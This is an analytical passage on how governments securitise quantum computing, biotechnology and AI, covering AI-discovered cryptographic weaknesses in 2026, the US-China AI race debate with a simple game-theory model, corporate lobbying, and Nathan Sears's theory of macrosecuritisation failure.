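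In 2021 the Commerce Department put several Chinese quantum organisations on the Entity List because it said they could help the Chinese armed forces break codes and detect submarines and stealth aircraft. In 2022 Biden issued a memorandum that called for both American leadership in quantum computing and protection against its risks, and set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to safer cryptography. In August 2023 he declared a national emergency over American investment in Chinese quantum technology, chips and AI. The United States has thus fully framed quantum technology as a security threat, by naming an adversary, citing a danger to its armed forces and invoking emergency powers.

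Other measures attracted little notice. In September 2024 the United States began to require export licences for quantum computers with 34 or more working qubits, the basic units of such a machine, if their error rates were low enough. Britain, France, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands adopted closely matching limits at about the same time, and officials gave little public explanation of the numbers. An ordinary computer can simulate 34 qubits by storing 2³⁴ values, which takes about 275 gigabytes of memory, well within reach of a large server. The error limit at 34 qubits was one mistake in 10,000 operations, which no commercial machine of that size had then achieved, so governments were restricting a future product. The American rule also made firms report when they shared controlled quantum technology with employees from China, Russia and some other countries. Researchers encountered these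 controls as paperwork, an example of the securitisation by routine that Bigo and Balzacq describe.

The defence against quantum computers, by contrast, was developed through an open process. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, invited cryptographers anywhere to propose post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. It received 82 submissions and invited everyone to attack them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke a late-stage candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three finished standards in 2024. Governments have no comparable forum for the computers themselves. The UN declared 2025 the International Year of Quantum Science and Technology, which promoted the science but did not involve negotiating rules.

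### The weaknesses that AI found in December 2026

AI endangered some of the same cryptography before any large quantum computer existed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* set out attacks, found with its Claude model, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK result by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. Checking subtler results, such as the AES attack, requires experts to examine what a proof states.

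A larger finding followed in November. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, an Anthropic employee sent a paper to about 20 cryptographers on the eve of a workshop at MIT and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The paper described a quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Anthropic published the work on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, newly formed by more than 20 cryptographers, judged that the attack fell far short of compromising the standards. The group's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum systems.

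Two days later the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to cryptography and told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up that move. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the published one, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On the same day the NSA and two other government bodies said jointly that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, since a weakness can be serious in the long run without being an immediate danger, but readers could choose whichever statement they preferred.

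On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public, and promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

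The reported private talks look more like securitisation than the public warnings do. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks began in the summer, that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only small teams working closely with the NSA should do such research. The accounts may describe the same request in different words. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from AFP, whose story appears in Khaleej Times as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' remark that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries suggests that they had not simply complied. If the reports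 are right, the NSA named an enemy and sought a limit on research, but its only audience was a handful of companies, and no legislature or public had the chance to accept or refuse.

### Why it matters who heard first

Cryptographers publish their algorithms and trust those that survive years of attack. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that the field plans for its algorithms to fail, and that open review and the standards process exist to deal with these failures. A researcher who finds a fault in a company's software normally tells the company first and gives it time to issue a repair before publishing. But a widely used algorithm has no owner to tell. A bank in Lagos and a ministry in Jakarta may rely on the same algorithm as the Pentagon, and both need to know how urgent the repair is.

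The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it can use a weakness that others do not know about to spy on them until they replace the algorithm. Its record supports both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it asked IBM to keep secret a powerful method of attack that IBM's designers had discovered. When academics rediscovered the method around 1990, they saw that the designers had built the American standard cipher to resist it. In 2014, however, NIST withdrew a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after Edward Snowden's leaks strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a back door in it.

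The case for what the companies did is strong. Replacing cryptography takes years, and a published method would help thieves immediately. The remedy already existed, so the companies could tell people to adopt it without explaining the attack. No international body had the staff or legal standing to receive such a secret. The review group, made up of independent experts, came together over a weekend.

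Withholding the details still leaves other countries dependent on American judgement. Britain had enough information to assess the discovery. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse called it new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in use. Most governments had only the public statements. The review group had urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Failed attacks are the evidence that gives people confidence in a replacement. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a similar point in July, saying that a powerful new form of public code-breaking could hardly arrive at a better time, with the world choosing new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

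In China, Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* presented foreign control of the best models as a national problem. The state-run newspaper cited an industry participant who called restricted access "a new technological chokepoint", and argued for strong Chinese models that could find and repair flaws. This is a new example of the familiar argument for technological self-reliance. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report of 30 November by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers. The findings make it less likely that secrecy will keep such discoveries in one country for long, though they do not show that Chinese models could match the secret American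 ones.

### Biotechnology, and a treaty without inspectors

In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, warned that China had made biotechnology a strategic priority for twenty years and was close to overtaking the United States. It predicted a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT's arrival and said that if China achieved it first, the United States would never catch up. The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years and for action within three years. It wanted to protect the American lead, the supply of medicines and the strength of the armed forces.

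Members of Congress had already proposed the BIOSECURE Act in 2024 to keep federal money away from Chinese biotechnology suppliers. They feared that these firms would pass Americans' genetic data to the Chinese state and leave drug makers dependent on a rival. Early versions named companies, including the gene-sequencing firm BGI and the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The House passed the bill by 306 votes to 81 that September, but the Senate did not take it up. In a survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's main American lobby, 79% of responding companies had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer.

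A softer version became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It does not name any companies but gives the White House budget office a year to publish a list of them. Agencies may not buy from listed companies or hire contractors that use those companies' equipment or services for government work, but existing contracts are exempt for up to five years. The audience had accepted that there was a threat and bargained over the remedy. China has its own version of this policy. It tightened its rules on foreigners' use of Chinese genetic material in 2019, and in 2023 it banned the export of certain gene-editing and cloning techniques for human use.

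Biotechnology, unlike the other fields, has a nearly universal treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly 190 states belong to it. It has no inspectorate, and although members have agreed to submit annual reports on relevant laboratories and outbreaks, many do not. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats, who can grow a weapon in the same vessels that make vaccines, while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. The first part of that argument is strong, but without a protocol members have no agreed way to test an accusation. When Russia alleged in 2022 that the United States was running military biological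 work in Ukraine, it asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Even a working system would not address the commission's main concern, because the convention deals with weapons and does not cover who makes the most medicines or holds the most genetic data. Officials who fear a deliberate plague have an incentive to seek inspections in every country, but those worried about losing an industry have an incentive to keep foreign inspectors out of it.

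### What sets AI apart

| Technology | Main threat named by US officials | What they want to protect | Main measures | International forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G networks | Huawei and ZTE, as possible tools of the Chinese state | Communications and infrastructure | National emergency, bans on equipment, trade restrictions | Standards bodies, which do not judge suppliers |
| Quantum computing | China's armed forces and code-breakers | Military advantage, past and present secrets | Export licences, investment limits, new cryptography | Open contests for algorithms, none for the machines |
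| Biotechnology | Chinese firms and the state behind them | Industrial lead, medicines, genetic data | Limits on federal purchasing and data sales | Biological Weapons Convention, without verification |
| AI | China, and lately foreign regulators | Technological lead and freedom to extend it | Controls on chips, classified tests of models | UN bodies and summits, without binding rules |

AI is harder to isolate than the other three because it has so many uses, whereas an operator can take a Huawei antenna off a mast by a set date. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* sets out the reasoning of those who think AI deserves security treatment: its applications are more varied than those of nuclear power, spread through industry and daily life, and are harder for governments to contain within borders than missiles. The same qualities make it difficult to write a narrow restriction,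 so officials control inputs such as chips or look for particular abilities such as hacking. The December findings also show how AI can alter the security of another technology. Governments had tied the retirement of old cryptography mainly to progress in quantum hardware, and AI gave them a separate reason to hurry.

Private companies also play a different part. In the Huawei case officials feared a foreign company, whereas in AI they depend on domestic companies to learn what the technology can do. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Discussing AI Model Testing With Developers*, but under the June order developers grant early access voluntarily. The White House also excluded models whose parameters anyone can download. Quantum and biotechnology companies hold secrets too, but the leading AI companies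 had found a flaw in shared infrastructure before the government's code-breakers announced one. In June officials had already told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian agency that might have told the public more, to stop publishing its model assessments, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported.

Speed may be the greatest difficulty for any shared rule. Nearly six years passed between the House committee's warning about Huawei and Australia's ban. The NSA's warning about cryptography already in use came about four months after Anthropic's public attack on HAWK, which nobody was yet using. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that after the NSA's warning the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to ask for international guardrails at the G20 summit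 in Miami. Most countries that use the affected cryptography would have no seat there, because the G20 is a group of large economies. Britain's timetable still gave its most important services until 2031 to change over and everyone else until 2035. Whitehouse called that sufficient, but OpenAI and Anthropic planned to finish in 2027.

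## Does talk of an AI race drive the rivalry, or only report it?

American politicians, executives and journalists often describe a race between the United States and China to build the most powerful AI. Some scholars think this talk helps to produce the race, because each government hears that the other is racing and speeds up its own work. Others think the two countries were already rivals and that leaders who talk of a race are describing that rivalry. If the first view is right, changing the language might slow the race, but a rivalry with deeper causes would continue regardless, and only agreements that governments could check would restrain it.

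### The case that talk produces the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers. They warned that these could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for descriptions of AI development that might encourage collaboration instead. They accepted that the talk partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

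*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) explains how talk of a race might drive the rivalry. When an American executive says that whoever leads in AI will control the world's economy and information, he is trying to influence officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing can read the same words. If they believe them, they must expect China to be permanently subordinate unless it catches up or stops the leader, for instance by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. Either response would convince Americans that the alarm was justified.

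As evidence, Werner points out that China answered American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. But China would probably have responded to the controls even if nobody had mentioned a race. The fund was also the third of its kind in ten years, so the policy began before American fears of losing an AI race took hold in about 2017.

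Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, writing that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thinks the real race is between companies, most of them American. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu gives evidence for this view in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that says it aims to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

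This is good evidence about China's published priorities, but a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The case also relies heavily on one scholar, Ó hÉigeartaigh. Liu's article draws on a study she wrote with him and others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites him when it casts doubt on whether China is racing. It also cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

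Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the race framing is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship, and that it deepens mistrust. Liu gives an example from a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark that Liu heard second-hand, but it suggests that race talk can weaken advocates of restraint in the rival country.

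Race talk can also imply that the Chinese are untrustworthy by nature. In 2023 Richard Moore, a US Air Force general, defended the ethics of American military AI by saying that Americans lived in a Judeo-Christian society and had "a moral compass", and that "not everybody does". Critics say such remarks echo the old Western fear of a "Yellow Peril" from Asia, which Americans directed at Japan in the 1980s. In 1982 two white men from the Detroit car industry, angry about lost jobs, beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage. The Chinese government can be a real rival even if some Americans talk about it in racist terms. But a government that blames the danger on Chinese culture will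 discount any Chinese offer of restraint.

### The case that the rivalry is real

The historian Niall Ferguson, of the Hoover Institution, thinks there are two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Ferguson (2026) calls both "barely controlled" and says their only limits are financial and physical. If he is right, governments would gain little by changing how they talk about AI.

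Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected a US government project, rather than private companies acting alone, to build superintelligence within years, and thought it would give its owner a military advantage decisive even against nuclear weapons. He predicted that China's leaders would eventually recognise this and put the state's resources behind their own programme. He concluded that the United States had to build far more computing capacity, protect its laboratories from spies and stay ahead.

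Aschenbrenner also presented this as a safety policy. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country one or two years ahead could pause for perhaps six months to make sure its systems obeyed people, but a country one or two months ahead would not dare to. A large lead would also let Washington offer other countries a safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, urging both sides to slow down is dangerous, because if only the more scrupulous side listens, it loses its lead and the time to be careful.

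Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China does not attack before the United States pulls ahead, and if Washington then cares enough about safety to spend its lead on it. They also doubt that an American monopoly would be safe from an American dictator. To get the money and powers for such a programme, a government would also have to persuade people that the nation's survival depended on winning, and then that it was safe to slow down. One discouraging precedent is the American atomic bomb programme, which began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first and continued after the United States learned that Germany had none.

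Security language can also support restraint. In early 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they thought an American bid for exclusive control could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps by cyberattack. They proposed a form of deterrence in which each power would know that rivals could sabotage any bid for dominance. Critics reply that governments can't easily see how close a rival is, or be sure that sabotage would stop it.

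The US government cites China's conduct as evidence that the race is real. Beijing announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that Biden's rules had held American companies back. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety would be letting any other nation set the global standard. An army can also use a general-purpose model whether or not its makers call it AGI, so the wording of a Chinese economic plan does little to reassure American military planners. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* accepts that strict secrecy and controls make sense for a government that is seriously preparing for a war fought with AI.

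### A game that separates the two positions

A simple game shows what the two sides disagree about. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

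Both states do best if both restrain, but restraining alone is the worst outcome. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* exceeds 2/3. At *p* = 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, but at *p* = 0.5, restraint is worth only 2.0 and racing 2.5.

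Those who blame the rhetoric think the United States and China are playing this game, which theorists call a stag hunt. A wave of speeches about a ruthless rival can lower *p* from 0.8 to 0.5, and a state that would otherwise have held back then races. The other state sees this and races too. Each gets 2 instead of 4 and takes the other's racing as confirmation of its suspicions.

Now suppose that the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 because the winner would gain lasting dominance. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Even a state certain of the other's restraint does better by racing, with 5 against 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Aschenbrenner's claim about decisive advantage implies that the great powers are in it. If so, reassurance won't stop the race, and the way out is an agreement that penalises cheating or makes it easy to detect.

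Rhetoric can affect the payoffs as well as the beliefs. Nobody has yet owned a superintelligence, so officials have to rely on what experts and companies tell them it would be worth. If the true payoff for racing alone is 3 and officials believe it is 5, they will race for a payoff that doesn't exist. A smaller exaggeration, to 3.5, also does harm, because restraint is then the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8.

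Risk framing changes a different number, the payoff when both states race. If a race would probably end with both losing control of their machines, that payoff might fall from 2 to −1. Racing is then worth 4*p* − 1, always one less than restraint, so even a state sure that its rival will race does better to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* explains why officials might not see it that way. Some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", and a government that thinks like that could accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid second place.

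*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing commonly say China would race whatever the United States did. On that view, *p* is zero, so racing is worth 2 and restraint 0, and American speeches can't lower *p* any further. The disagreement is therefore largely about what Chinese leaders would do if the United States held back, which nobody has tested.

The numbers are invented, and real governments choose repeatedly and can partly observe each other. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that experts often misjudge its abilities. In the Cold War, governments could count missile silos by satellite. With AI, each side has to infer more from what the other says, which makes careless rhetoric more dangerous.

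### Who talks about a race, and who believes it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied who uses the language of competition. It searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". It then sorted them by whether the writer or speaker wanted to explain the world, motivate people to change something, or criticise the framing itself.

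Most uses of the competition frame were explanations. The number of articles with the frame grew, but its share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, as reporting on the subject became more varied. Americans who used the frame to motivate came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Foreigners who did so came most often from the French and Russian governments. The prevalence of explanations gives some support to the view that the talk mostly reports a rivalry, but a news story that explains the world as a race can still persuade readers that there is one. Reuters publishes more plain news than *Defense One*, so the mix of purposes depends on the choice of outlets. The study ends before the chip controls of 2022 and the release of ChatGPT.

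Experiments can test whether such messages change minds. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, randomly assigned Americans to groups. One group read an article in which a national security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to use AI for all humanity. All participants then answered questions about military spending on AI and cooperation with China.

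The nationalist article made little difference. Musk's warning cut agreement with more military investment by 27%, while Hawking's had no comparable effect even though both raised the danger of war, which is a reason for caution about the result. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of race talk, because the researchers told every participant, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Many respondents wanted both investment and cooperation.

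Warnings about China in general seem to be more persuasive. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, which does not concern AI, reports an experiment in which such warnings moved the foreign policy views of Democrats and Republicans in parallel, whoever delivered them. But Chinese and American leaders' beliefs matter most in the game, and researchers cannot randomly assign those leaders to hear different speeches.

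In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that, whatever Biden's senior staff had said in public, every private conversation with them came back to China. Biden's public texts had put much more weight on shared risks. In this case, at least, the officials believed in the rivalry more strongly than they said in public, so the race talk was not a show for voters. They may still have got the belief from other people's rhetoric. Liu traces it to a small network of researchers, company founders and think tanks, several of them funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. She discloses that the same foundation, under its new name, is Transformer's main funder.

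American policy has also departed from the rhetoric. Trump talks more about winning the AI race than Biden did, but he has let Nvidia sell China more powerful chips, the opposite of what would be expected if race talk determined policy. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They add that the United States and China have nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the consensus that security comes before sales to rivals was breaking down, and the administration's new priority was to export American chips and models around the world.

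Trump's advisers were partly talking about a different race, one for market share. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The runner-up in such a race loses income and influence, but another contest follows. In the terms of the game, restraining alone and coming second both have payoffs well above zero. A foreign government that hears talk of an AI race therefore has to guess whether the speaker means an existential struggle or commercial competition.

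### Companies that invoke China

Private companies can't impose secrecy or export bans, but they can act as securitising actors by persuading officials who can. They do not always succeed. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

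Companies have also used the argument to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators investigating a privacy scandal that limits on innovation in fields such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of the most powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In its 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and cited the rivalry in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data.

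*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up rules at home and reducing international initiatives to statements of principle so as not to lose the lead. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, describes the race as a "critical asset" that brings these companies government patronage. Securitisation usually expands the state's powers, but in these cases the speakers invoke a threat to keep the state from regulating them.

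The companies have a serious reply, because rules do take time and money to follow, and fifty American states with different AI laws could burden developers with requirements that a Chinese competitor would not have to meet. As even Werner accepts, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI as a winner-take-all contest in early writings, so they did not invent the idea for a particular bill. A claim is not false just because the person making it stands to gain. Soon after his essay appeared, for example, Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund, which is now worth more than $1.5 billion and is mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have written the essay to promote his investments, or he may have invested in what he believed.

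The reply is weakest where companies claim that any rule would help China. China regulates its developers too, and since 2023 has required public chatbots to pass an official security assessment before launch. The industry also disagrees about what the race requires. Amodei cites the Chinese threat as a reason to restrict chip exports, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the restrictions misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Since companies use the race to justify opposite policies, officials need to ask what each rule would cost, how much it would slow developers and what danger it would reduce.

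Voters seem able to make that distinction. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race, and in a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. But the results differ when pollsters ask people to choose between leadership and stricter rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In an earlier survey by the firm, most also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll that a coalition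 of artists commissioned to support its campaign for limits on AI.

So the public has accepted that there is a contest, but not the remedy that many companies propose. That may not hold the companies back much, because the consent they need is that of legislators and officials, whom they can reach with money as well as arguments. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

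## Why have great powers failed to treat dangerous technologies as a danger to everyone?

Some of the Americans who talk about a race with China also say that AI could escape human control and harm every country, but fear of China has shaped more of American policy. Governments faced a similar choice over atomic and biological weapons, and the international relations scholar Nathan Sears tried to explain why they so rarely put humanity first. Sears (2020) warned in *Existential Security* that treating man-made threats to human survival as matters of national security could make them worse. He worked out his explanation in a doctoral dissertation, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He was still developing it when he died in March 2023.

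### Two fears in competition

Sears called the great powers' failure to treat a dangerous technology as a threat to everyone "macrosecuritisation failure". Leaders hear two accounts of such a technology. In one, the technology threatens humanity and the remedy is joint control, while in the other, a rival who gets the technology threatens the nation and the remedy is to get it first. The same facts can support both accounts. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and enforce the response, so the outcome depends on which account the great powers believe, and macrosecuritisation fails when they fear each other more than the technology.

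According to Sears, three things decide whether great powers treat a dangerous technology as a danger to everyone. The first is how stable the distribution of power is. A state that expects to be about as strong in ten years as today can accept limits, but a state that is losing a lead, or catching up with one, worries that a limit will lock it into an unfavourable position. The second is which domestic actors have the attention of the audiences that matter, and what those actors want. Generals, weapons laboratories, scientists and companies all make claims about danger, and some have much better access than others. The third is what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

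Sears redefined "great power" to mean a state able to destroy humanity, and counted the United States, Russia and China as the only three. In his account, the other 190 or so governments can argue that a technology endangers everyone, but they can't make that view prevail.

### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1946

Some scientists saw the atomic bomb as a danger to everyone before it existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping for an agreement on control before an arms race started. In September the two leaders decided to keep the secret and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities in case he leaked it to the Russians.

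The idea of international control gained official backing after Hiroshima. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, on 24 January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission. In March, a group advising the US State Department, whose leading thinker was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, published the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report argued that inspectors could never keep up with national atomic industries, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to guess its owner's intentions.

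President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946 (quoted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). The speech had everything a macrosecuritising move needs. But Baruch had added a demand that no state be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had a monopoly. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All bombs, which only the United States then had, would be banned and destroyed first, and the veto would remain.

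In July 1946 the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 1 August Truman signed a law that cut off atomic information even to Britain, which had helped build the bomb. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

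All of Sears's conditions pointed towards failure. Power was shifting, since everyone expected the American atomic monopoly to end but nobody knew when. Scientists had enough influence in Washington to win civilian control of the atomic programme, but too little to persuade Congress to share it with other countries. Matthew Rendall judges in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) that Truman was only half persuaded of the danger to humanity and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

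### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972

The superpowers did agree to ban biological weapons. In August 1968, at disarmament talks in Geneva, Britain proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for other countries. His advisers thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, but might give poor countries a cheap way to threaten rich ones. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but gave way in March 1971. That August the superpowers submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

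Here the conditions favoured agreement. The superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces and had been negotiating limits on missiles since November 1969. Nixon didn't expect to need the germ weapons he gave up, and the American armed forces had little attachment to them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who opposed the weapons, could put his case to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger.

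Sears counted the convention as a case in which the great powers agreed on a threat to humanity, along with nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. He counted the control of atomic energy, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI as failures. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute, his Cambridge colleague Belfield (2023) questions the first list, because the Soviet Union broke the convention and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty made this easier because complaints go to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The British draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a state had used such weapons.

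### AI since 2014

Sears dated his third case from 2014. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea that machines smarter than people might end human history to a wide audience. The US Defense Department also announced a strategy for keeping its military lead, partly through robots and autonomous systems. The ideas of AI as a threat to humanity and as a source of military advantage therefore reached Washington at about the same time.

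The national story has had more official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, as Rendall and colleagues report. The commission treated the atomic bomb as a model of how to win, and scholars often make the same comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys models that combine the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. It also describes Barnhart's work on the Cold War space race, which stressed prestige as a motive. Prestige does not fit easily into Sears's scheme, because a government that seeks it may not much fear either its rival or the technology.

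Judging by speeches and lobbying since 2014, the politics of AI resemble those of 1946 more than those of 1972. China's rise makes the future balance of power uncertain, the companies that build AI have far better access to officials than their critics do, and Trump has described AI mainly as something to win. One difference from 1946 is that AI was already a commercial product when governments began to worry about it, so a leader who chose restraint would have to confront an industry as well as a rival.

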